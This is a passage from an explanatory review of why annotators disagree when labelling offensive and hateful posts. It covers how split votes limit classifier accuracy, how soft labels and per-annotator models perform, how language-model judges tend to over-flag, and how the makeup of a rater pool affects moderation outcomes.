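| D3CODE (data from Davani and colleagues) | 4,309 | 4,402 | Care | Interactions, but no text features |
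| CTDP (toxic comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan) | 10,958 | 97,489 | Willingness to see the post; wish to have it removed | Interactions between annotator characteristics |

The text features were mostly expected ones, such as negative words and slurs. They make up 5 of the 7 surviving effects in the first dataset and 11 of 15 in the second. These effects describe what raises or lowers ratings in general. They cancel out when two people rate the same post, so they aren't evidence that the text causes disagreement or that it matters more than the annotator.

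#### Why traits disappeared from POPQUORN

The POPQUORN paper reported rating differences by race and age. Maurer and colleagues reproduced the analysis and found that every significant trait effect was no longer significant once they added a random intercept for each annotator. For example, Black annotators' ratings were 0.18 points higher than the comparison group's in the original model and 0.19 points higher in the new one, with a standard error 3.6 times larger.

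The original model treated 13,036 ratings as nearly independent, although they came from only 262 people. If one annotator is unusually strict, her 50 ratings all reflect the same strictness and can't count as 50 separate pieces of evidence about the effect of race. The new analysis can't rule out an effect of race, because 262 people are too few to tell.

The larger standard error also gives a rough idea of how much personal standards vary. Adding the intercept multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of items each annotator rates and ρ is the share of the variance unexplained by the text and the traits that comes from lasting differences between annotators. With 50 items each and a factor of 3.6, ρ is about 0.24. On this estimate, about a quarter of the disagreement that recorded traits leave unexplained comes from some annotators being consistently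 stricter than others.

This is close to the 19% that Abercrombie and colleagues' repeated labels implied for offensive language. Davani and colleagues' figure of 39.5% is higher, but their participants rated everything in one session of about 13 minutes. In a session that short, a passing mood or a habit of choosing high numbers would look like a personal standard. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, but they all suggest that personal standards explain more disagreement than demographic groups do, and that much of the disagreement is specific to one person and one post.

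#### Moral values and reactions to the post

Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE annotators into two equal groups and fitted the model to each. Care survived in both, which makes it the most convincing general trait in the study. Only about half of all the surviving effects appeared in both groups, even though the posts, instructions and mix of annotators were the same. A link between a trait and a label found in one pool of annotators may therefore not hold in another.

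CTDP was too large to analyse in full, so the team used three subsets, about 16% of the data. Only two annotator characteristics were linked to toxicity ratings in all three. People rated a post as more toxic if they didn't want to see it, or if they thought the platform should remove it.

These answers are about the specific post and come very close to calling it toxic. Saying that an annotator rated a post toxic because she wanted it removed explains little about why she objected to it. The link between these answers and the toxicity ratings does suggest that many of the ratings were deliberate, because someone who picks the wrong rating by accident is unlikely to make a matching mistake on the question about removal.

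### Swear words and slurs

In POPQUORN, abusive words made little difference to younger annotators' ratings, but the older the annotators were, the more such words raised their ratings. Age had no detectable effect by itself in the model, so older annotators didn't appear to be stricter in general. Similarly, in D3CODE, women gave higher ratings than men to posts with slurs related to prostitution.

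Some interactions between annotators' identities and features of the text are accidents of the data. In the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, Hindu annotators appeared to react differently to posts with many misspellings and slang words. Maurer and colleagues looked at the posts and found that Hindu annotators had happened to receive more of them and had tended to rate them as not hateful.

The model also misses personal standards specific to swearing. The intercept v_j makes an annotator stricter or more lenient about everything, so it can't represent someone who always objects to swear words but tolerates other insults. Unless her age or another recorded trait happens to predict her dislike, the model treats it as unexplained variation. Maurer and colleagues could have let the effect of swear words vary from person to person, but they considered this infeasible because the computation was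 already taking days for each dataset. Some of what looks like a reaction to one post may therefore be a consistent standard for swear words.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder case because the same word can be an attack or a sign of solidarity. In Sap and colleagues' second study, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more racist than liberals did, and the gap was more than twice as large for posts with a reclaimed form of the n-word.

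*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* tested that expectation with 21 annotators from the communities targeted by three slurs. They labelled 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the f-word) and a slur against women (the b-word). The posts didn't reveal who wrote them, so annotators said whether they would want each one reported as hate speech if the author belonged to the targeted group, and whether they would if the author didn't. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

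| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the word derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Agreement was low throughout, even when everyone made the same assumption about the author. Some of the disagreement was about what posts meant. One annotator read a post about women who "want a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé's album, and another thought it was nonsense. In interviews with seven of the annotators, the researchers found that people's upbringing and history with a word also affected how they judged it.

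The study had only a few annotators per word and recruited them through organisations for people who work in AI, so it can't represent these communities. It also had no outsiders for comparison. Membership may still matter on average, as it did in the *ModelCitizens* experiment, where outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. But the low agreement shows that these annotators didn't apply the same standard despite their shared identity. A builder who recruits one or two members of a community will learn how those people judge a slur, but other members might judge it differently.

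## What disagreement means for gold labels and the models trained on them

When 60% of all possible annotators would call a post offensive, five of them drawn at random still return the opposite majority about 32% of the time. This happens whenever two or fewer of the five say "offensive":

0.4⁵ + 5(0.6)(0.4⁴) + 10(0.6²)(0.4³) = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317

If 80% of annotators would call the post offensive, the figure falls to about 6%.

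A dataset builder knows the votes but has to infer the level of support for a label among annotators in general. After a 3 to 2 vote, the likelihood of a level of support *p* for the winning label is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*)². If all levels were equally likely before the vote, there is a 66% chance that most annotators would agree with the three. The table gives the chance for other votes.

| Recorded vote | Chance that most annotators agree with the gold label | Chance that a second panel of five would reverse it |
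|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 66% | 39% |
| 4 to 1 | 89% | 20% |
| 5 to 0 | 98% | 6% |

As with HateXplain, unstable labels limit a model's accuracy. The middle column shows a rough ceiling, the score of a model that always predicts the majority opinion of the whole population. On the full Leonardelli dataset, that model would score about 86%. A model could score higher only by learning the habits of the particular annotators or by chance.

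Opinions about real tweets are less evenly spread. Fitting the calculation to the votes in the Leonardelli dataset still gives an average chance of 66% that most annotators would agree with a 3 to 2 label. But the chance is about 74% for "not offensive" labels and 57% for "offensive" ones, because tweets that most people find offensive are rarer. For "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter", the chance that most annotators would agree with the "offensive" label is therefore only slightly better than even.

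A real relabelling gave similar results. Leonardelli and colleagues relabelled 1,173 tweets from the 2020 OffensEval competition, and the new majority contradicted the old gold label on 75 of them. Half of those 75 tweets had split the new annotators 3 to 2. The new majority reversed the label on about a third of all tweets with a 3 to 2 split, compared with 3% or 4% of the rest. The new instructions differed slightly from the old ones, which may account for some of the reversals.

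### Scores at each level of agreement

Most systems in the 2020 competition had an F1 above 0.90, which suggested the problem was nearly solved. Leonardelli and colleagues used their new votes to rescore 81 of the 85 entries at each agreement level. They also tested their own classifier, which they trained on 1,800 tweets with 5 to 0 or 4 to 1 votes.

| Votes on the test tweets | Average F1, OffensEval systems | F1, Leonardelli classifier |
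|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.915 | 0.860 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.817 | 0.768 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.656 | 0.574 |

The competition's scores were high partly because annotators disagreed about few of its tweets. The same systems would have scored much lower on a test set with more 3 to 2 votes, but part of the drop would have come from unstable labels rather than faults in the systems.

One remedy is to change how models are scored. Mitchell Gordon and co-authors (2021) proposed the disagreement deconvolution, a measure that uses estimates of annotators' consistency to separate their stable opinions from noise. Researchers can then test a model against those opinions instead of a majority label.

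A model that reproduced every majority label in the Leonardelli dataset would score 100% on the usual test but match only 83% of the individual votes. It would contradict two annotators on every tweet that split them 3 to 2 and one on every tweet that split them 4 to 1. Some of those contradicted votes are slips, so 83% is too low a score. Separating noise from opinion is meant to correct for that.

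### Which causes give a classifier trouble

Sandri and colleagues took the best classifier from the 2021 study and scored it separately on each cause of disagreement. The table gives the percentage of labels it got right, averaged over 20 training runs. The last column is the average of the two before it, so both classes count equally regardless of size.

| Subtype | All tweets | Offensive tweets | Not offensive tweets | Average of the two classes |
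|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 75.7 | 89.5 | 39.8 | 64.6 |
| Rhetorical question | 71.8 | 65.8 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| No context | 71.3 | 43.8 | 77.1 | 60.4 |
| Reported speech | 70.4 | 60.2 | 73.9 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 68.8 | 74.1 | 65.0 | 69.6 |
| Word play | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Personal bias | 65.0 | 63.4 | 65.9 | 64.6 |
| Sarcasm | 63.7 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Analogy | 60.6 | 70.5 | 51.8 | 61.2 |
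| False assertion | 53.0 | 37.2 | 65.9 | 51.6 |

The classifier's overall score is highest for tweets with swearing, but largely because it treats swear words as a sign of offence. The figures imply that 309 of the 427 tweets in this category had an offensive majority label. Labelling all 427 offensive would have been right 72% of the time, and the classifier was right 76% of the time. It flagged about 71 of the 118 tweets that the majority considered harmless, so a platform that used it to delete tweets would remove many harmless ones that contain swearing.

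Personal bias looks ten points harder than Swearing in the first column, but the two are level in the last. The classifier's errors on Personal bias are split evenly between the classes, but its score of 65.0% is barely above the 64.2% it would have got by labelling every one of those tweets harmless.

The classifier missed more than half of the offensive tweets coded No context, which is the opposite of its problem with swearing. It may have missed them because what made them offensive was in an earlier tweet. The scores for the rarest subtypes are much less certain. There were only 20 false assertions, for example, so a handful of different votes could have changed their ranking.

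For every subtype (supposed cause of disagreement) except Analogy, the classifier did better on 4 to 1 votes than on 3 to 2 votes. Sandri and colleagues attribute this to the majority label being nearly arbitrary when the vote is 3 to 2.

### Whether disputed items help in training

Disputed labels could also do harm during training. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) explains that two posts containing the same phrase may go to different annotators. If most of one group object to the phrase and most of the other group do not, the posts get opposite gold labels. A model trained on both then learns from contradictory examples, even though every annotator was consistent.

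The results of Leonardelli and colleagues fit this explanation. A classifier trained on 900 unanimous tweets had an F1 of 0.746, about the same as one trained on those tweets plus 1,800 disputed ones (0.745). Leaving out only the tweets with 3 to 2 votes from the larger set gave 0.755. Training on 900 tweets with 3 to 2 votes gave 0.639, worse than the 0.667 of a classifier trained only on an older, general collection of abusive tweets.

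The experiment with random labels showed that the closest votes still contain some information. When the 3 to 2 tweets were only a third of the training set, their real labels also helped, though less, with an F1 of 0.745 compared with 0.719 when those tweets had random labels. Some researchers had suggested settling close votes by tossing a coin, which would discard that information.

#### Adding one cause at a time

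Sandri and colleagues tested whether some kinds of disputed tweet are more useful than others. They started with the 1,800 tweets that had clear majorities and added tweets on which annotators had split 3 to 2, one category at a time. The table gives F1 on disputed test tweets from each category.

| Training tweets | Subjectivity | Missing information | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 and 4 to 1 only | 68.95 | 70.78 | 65.64 |
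| Plus all 3 to 2 tweets | 68.79 | 69.71 | 66.31 |
| Plus 3 to 2 tweets from Subjectivity | 68.55 | 69.29 | 65.48 |
| Plus 3 to 2 tweets from Missing information | 68.93 | 70.84 | 65.79 |
| Plus 3 to 2 tweets from Ambiguity | 69.07 | 69.48 | 64.58 |

The differences on Subjectivity were not significant. On the other two categories, the best training set was significantly better than the worst, but by less than two points. Sandri and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider the type of disagreement before deciding whether to remove disputed tweets.

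The table supports that reading only weakly. Adding Missing information tweets to the training data appeared to help on that category, but the score was only 0.06 points higher than with no tweets that split annotators 3 to 2. Adding Ambiguous tweets gave the worst result on the Ambiguous category, which Sandri and colleagues attribute to its variety, from puns to headlines. The additions were also small and unequal, with 406 tweets for Subjectivity, 127 for Missing information and 123 for Ambiguity.

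In another experiment, they trained the classifier to decide whether a tweet was offensive and, at the same time, to predict how much the annotators had agreed, which might have taught it something useful about borderline cases. The largest improvement in any category was 0.45 points, and none of the differences were significant. Because the second task covered only the level of agreement, the experiment doesn't test whether information about the causes of disagreement would help.

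#### One output for each annotator

Another way to avoid contradictory labels is to predict each annotator's label separately and then combine the predictions. *Dealing with Disagreements* did this for 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. The model had a shared component that processed the post, followed by a separate output for each annotator. Taking the majority of the 18 predictions gave an F1 of 59.5 against the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training 18 separate models with no shared component gave 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts to learn from.

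The separate outputs can also be used to measure the model's uncertainty. If a share *q* of them predict hate speech, their variance is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.049 when the model's final answer was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, which corresponds to about one and about four of the 18 outputs differing from the majority. It also tracked human disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty, so a platform could use it to choose which posts to send to a person for review.

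The method needs many labels from each annotator, which large crowdsourced datasets rarely have. It may also fail on other datasets. On HateXplain, separate outputs lowered accuracy on posts where annotators disagreed, but they also made the model less confident when it was wrong.

In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) applied a related method to three datasets, including the Leonardelli tweets. They first trained an ordinary model on majority labels and recorded its confidence, the average probability it gave the gold label during training. On the tweets, confidence correlated with annotator agreement at 0.44, although the training data did not include the individual votes.

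They then trained a second model to predict each annotator's label. Overall, it was more confident about majority votes than dissenting ones, but on items where the first model's confidence had been below 0.5, it was more confident about the dissenting ones. Anand and colleagues take this as evidence that the second model learned from minority opinions that the first had lost.

The way they selected these items weakens the evidence. With two labels, a model that gives the gold label less than half the probability must give the dissenters' label more than half. A second model that makes similar predictions would probably do the same, whether or not it had learned anything about individual annotators. The result does suggest that some majority labels are inconsistent with the labels on similar tweets elsewhere in the data, as one would expect if close votes often produce the wrong label.

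### Current models on contested comments

The most thorough recent test comes from *What Majority Labels Hide*, published in November 2026. It introduces MuDAS, a set of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not, and they split 2 to 1 on 34.1% of the comments.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these splits. The annotators had detailed guidelines with examples, and they averaged 98.3% on hidden test comments. When they labeled 96 comments a second time, they repeated their own label 93.4% of the time on average, whereas two annotators of the same dialect agreed on only about 77% of comments. Stable differences between annotators account for about 71% of the disagreement here, by the same formula that gave 19% for the Leonardelli tweets.

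The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the earlier experiment repeated only strongly disputed tweets, and people are more likely to change their minds about those. The 71% will also be too high if the 96 repeated comments were easier than average. Still, the 71% is a good reason not to treat dissent in MuDAS as noise.

#### Opposite errors behind similar scores

The study compared two kinds of model. The first were encoders, small language models like BERT, which the researchers trained on the labelled comments. The others were large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which received the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 on all three dialects together and the better encoder, AraBERT, scored 0.771. (The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each class.)

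Both kinds of model were wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments and on 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. A randomly chosen annotator would disagree with the majority on a third of contested comments, so many of the models' errors there match the outvoted annotator's label.

False alarms made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's mistakes, and it flagged more than half of the comments that only one annotator had called sexist. The encoders' errors were more evenly split between false alarms and misses, but they missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, compared with 3% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

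One person sorted 245 of the errors by type. Among the 89 false alarms that only GPT-5.6 Terra raised, 35 were religious advice or rules about modesty, such as a comment telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation, not a choice. Another 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. The encoders alone missed 73 sexist comments, often because the sexism was implied or was one remark in a longer comment. In one of these comments, which all three annotators had labeled sexist, a pharmacist claimed that spinsters and divorced women take most psychiatric medication.

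Unstable labels can't explain all of these errors, because all three annotators had accepted 23 of the 35 religious comments and objected to 35 of the 73 comments that the encoders missed. A platform choosing between the models by their overall scores would not know that one was likely to delete religious discussion and the other to leave implicit sexism online.

#### What soft labels changed

The researchers also trained the encoders on soft labels (shares of votes), which hardly changed macro-F1. Soft labels reduced the distance between the predicted and actual share of votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but increased it on unanimous comments in six.

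Suppose a model trained on majority labels predicts a 95% chance of "sexist" for every comment that looks sexist, and training it on soft labels instead lowers this to 80%. The new prediction is closer to the actual share of annotators who said "sexist" when two of three did (67%), but further from it when all three did. Soft labels have lowered the model's confidence equally on all these comments, without helping it predict which ones annotators disagree about.

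A further test supports this reading. If a model could recognise contested comments, its predictions for them should be closer to an even split than its predictions for unanimous ones. The researchers measured how often this was true for random pairs of one contested and one unanimous comment, where chance is 50%. It was true for 58% to 67% of pairs with the Arabic encoders, 54% to 62% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and 59% to 60% with a simple model that only counts words.

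This is a problem for plans to send contested posts to human moderators automatically. The result from Gab was more encouraging. The difference may be because the MuDAS comments all came from discussions about gender and the researchers deliberately included many that looked sexist, which left fewer plainly harmless comments to distinguish from the contested ones. Using a separate output for each annotator didn't reliably help either.

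### Whether language models are overconfident

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 large language models on the whole Leonardelli dataset without training them on it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, did best overall. The last column repeats the ceiling from the re-vote calculation.

| Votes | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, accuracy | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
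| 5 to 0 | 85.2 | 94.0% | 98% |
| 4 to 1 | 74.6 | 80.7% | 89% |
| 3 to 2 | 57.1 | 59.9% | 66% |

Most of the decline that Lu and colleagues present as a failure to resolve subjective cases would have happened even to a model with perfect knowledge of majority opinion. Accuracy fell by 34 points between the first row and the last, and the ceiling fell by 32. The F1 scores are almost the same as those of the small classifier that Leonardelli and colleagues trained in 2021, although the two sets of test tweets were not identical. This also suggests that the labels limit the scores more than the models do.

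A stronger finding is that the models tended to flag disputed tweets as offensive. On average, they correctly labelled only 45.8% of the tweets that annotators had judged not offensive by 3 to 2. GPT-4o was an exception. Its published scores imply that it did about equally well on 3 to 2 tweets whether the majority had judged them offensive or not.

#### Measuring confidence

Lu and colleagues measured each model's confidence by prompting it at five temperatures, which control the randomness of its responses, and averaging the answers. A model that output "offensive" four times out of five scored 0.8. They then calculated the average squared difference between these scores and the share of annotators who chose "offensive".

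On tweets that split annotators 3 to 2, GPT-4o's average squared difference from the annotators was 0.19. A model that gave 0.5 for each tweet would have scored 0.01, and one with GPT-4o's accuracy that never changed its answer would have scored 0.24. GPT-4o was therefore much closer to a model that always gives the same answer. Adding examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on these tweets by up to three points but slightly increased the squared difference. Lu and colleagues report that including disputed tweets in training improved both accuracy and the match with human judgments.

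Repeating an answer shows that a model has a settled best guess, not that it predicts everyone would agree, so "overconfident" is a strong word for this. Someone who knows that 60% of people find a post offensive will answer "offensive" every time if the only choices are yes and no. In the MuDAS study, GPT-5.6 Terra's predictions were closer to the real votes when it was asked how many of three annotators would say "sexist" than when it was asked a yes-or-no question, but it still couldn't reliably pick out the contested comments.

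#### Later evidence

Other work suggests that how a model is trained affects how well it predicts disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers predicted the majority label better than they predicted the share of annotators who would dissent. Longer reasoning didn't help these models, but step-by-step reasoning did help models trained on human feedback. A possible explanation is that rewarding a single correct answer trains a model to give one even when no single answer is correct.

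Models are not always overconfident, though. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about questions that human annotators disagreed on. Those questions concerned court opinions, and the annotators could choose a neutral answer, so the result may not apply to tweets with two possible labels.

The tendency to flag too much has appeared elsewhere. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model labelled machine-written texts that people had already labelled. Its labels differed from theirs on 1,066 texts, 748 of which only the model labelled hateful.

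Rewording the question can reduce this tendency. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The model flagged 30.2% of them when asked a single question, and 21.8% when asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Classifiers trained on the two-question labels did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost, and they still did better when the scoring accounted for disagreement among annotators.

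People are still necessary, because Hakimi and colleagues used 1,200 comments with several human votes each to decide which classifier was better. They also had an expert relabel 120 of these without seeing the votes, and the expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those with unanimous votes. The expert must therefore have agreed less often on comments with split votes, so expert review doesn't remove the uncertainty in a close vote.

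### Whose votes decide

Adding annotators makes a majority label more stable, but it can't make up for a pool that leaves people out. If 60% of the pool would call a post harmless, a majority of a random panel of 101 will almost always call it harmless, even if most of the people the post concerns would call it offensive.

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated how the makeup of the rater pool affects moderation. They used about 500,000 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The 16,221 American raters had also said whether each comment should be removed. For the same comment, the predicted chance that a rater would ask for removal was 33% for women and 30% for men. Among racial groups, Asian raters asked for removal most often, at 39%.

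Each simulation drew a team of 20 raters with a chosen demographic mix. For each comment, one team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed up. Chen and Lee then calculated how much of the toxicity each group perceived had been removed, and repeated this with 2,000 teams for each mix.

| Pool of moderators | Reduction for women | Reduction for men |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the US population | 17.5% | 14.9% |
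| Matched to Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men | 12.1% | 15.0% |

Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four realistic pools, between 10.6% and 13.5%. The reduction was 9.3% to 11.4% for lesbian, gay and bisexual users, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. Even a representative pool did not close these gaps, because a group that is a small share of the population is also a small share of the pool.

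These effects are surprisingly large, given that demographic traits explain so little of the disagreement about individual posts. When Chen and Lee raised the share of men in the pool from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%, although men and women differed by only three points in how often they asked for removal. The method itself may produce part of the effect. Each comment had only about five ratings, so a group's view of it could rest on one person. If that person was also the moderator, and her own rating counted, her decision would automatically match her group's view.

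Chen and Lee also ran versions in which several moderators voted on each comment, using a statistical model to estimate the votes that raters had not cast. The pattern persisted, and when five moderators decided by majority vote, Black users remained less protected than white users until Black moderators made up about 60% of the pool. This makes it less likely that the whole effect is an artifact of the method, but the estimated votes depend on a model that used raters' demographics.

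#### Choosing a panel on purpose

Chen and Lee recommend jury learning, a method that Mitchell Gordon and co-authors proposed in 2022. The model learns to predict how individual annotators would label a post. A developer then specifies a jury, and the model returns that jury's predicted verdict. The jury could be six women and six men, for example, or include more members of the group a post is about. Developers can change the jury and see which verdicts change.

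This makes the choice of annotators explicit, whereas an ordinary majority vote reflects whoever signed up for the work. The method still has to predict how people will vote, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that traits such as age, gender and race barely improved their models' predictions for annotators who were not in the training data. A jury will be more credible if its members are annotators whose past labels the model was trained on than if they are defined only by demographic traits.

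A panel of language models would not be a simple substitute for human annotators. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that six models often disagreed about the same machine-written answers, particularly on subjective criteria. The models' differences also have no obvious connection to the differences between the people a platform serves.

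### Matching the response to the cause

If the causes of disagreement differ, so should the responses. Researchers have tested some of these far more directly than others.

| Suspected cause | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labelling | Discard the label or the annotator | Tested. Leaving 3 to 2 tweets out of training raised F1 by 0.01, but this also discards sincere votes |
| Missing context | Show annotators the conversation | Tested. It removed about 8% of disagreement among the Ljubljana students |
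| An unclear task | Rewrite the rule or split the question | Tested. Detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of disagreement in the British experiment |
| Differing opinions | Keep the distribution of votes | Tested, with mixed results. Soft labels helped on contested Arabic comments and hurt on unanimous ones |
| A pool that leaves people out | Choose the panel deliberately | Simulated by Chen and Lee |

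Hakimi and colleagues provide some further support for splitting the question. In an early trial with one broad question, Fleiss' kappa was just 0.175. After they split the question in two, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 in the next trial and 0.43 in the main study. The trials were separate, so other changes may have contributed.

The text usually doesn't show why annotators split, so a builder can try the responses in order of what they would reveal. For the Fox News tweet, she could first add a rule on whether companies count as targets, show annotators the thread, and collect new votes. If the annotators now agree, the old split was not a firm difference of opinion, and the labels don't need to preserve it. If they still disagree, she could ask them again two weeks later to see whether their views are stable. Modelling each side would be worthwhile only if they are.

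Keeping the distribution of labels helps even a platform that must decide yes or no. A majority label fixes the threshold at 50%. Suppose a platform considers deleting an acceptable post three times as bad as leaving up an offensive one. If a share *p* of its users find a post offensive, and the platform weighs each user's view equally, the harm of deleting it is 3(1 − *p*) and the harm of leaving it up is *p*. Deletion is better only when *p* is above 75%. Under that rule, a tweet that annotators voted offensive by 3 to 2 would stay up, while a model trained on majority labels would learn to remove it.

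The threshold's usefulness depends on how accurately *p* is estimated. Five votes give only a rough estimate, and the MuDAS results suggest that current models don't reliably improve on it for individual comments. A platform could collect more votes on posts near the threshold, where they are most likely to change the decision, and save money by collecting fewer on posts that nearly everyone judges the same way.
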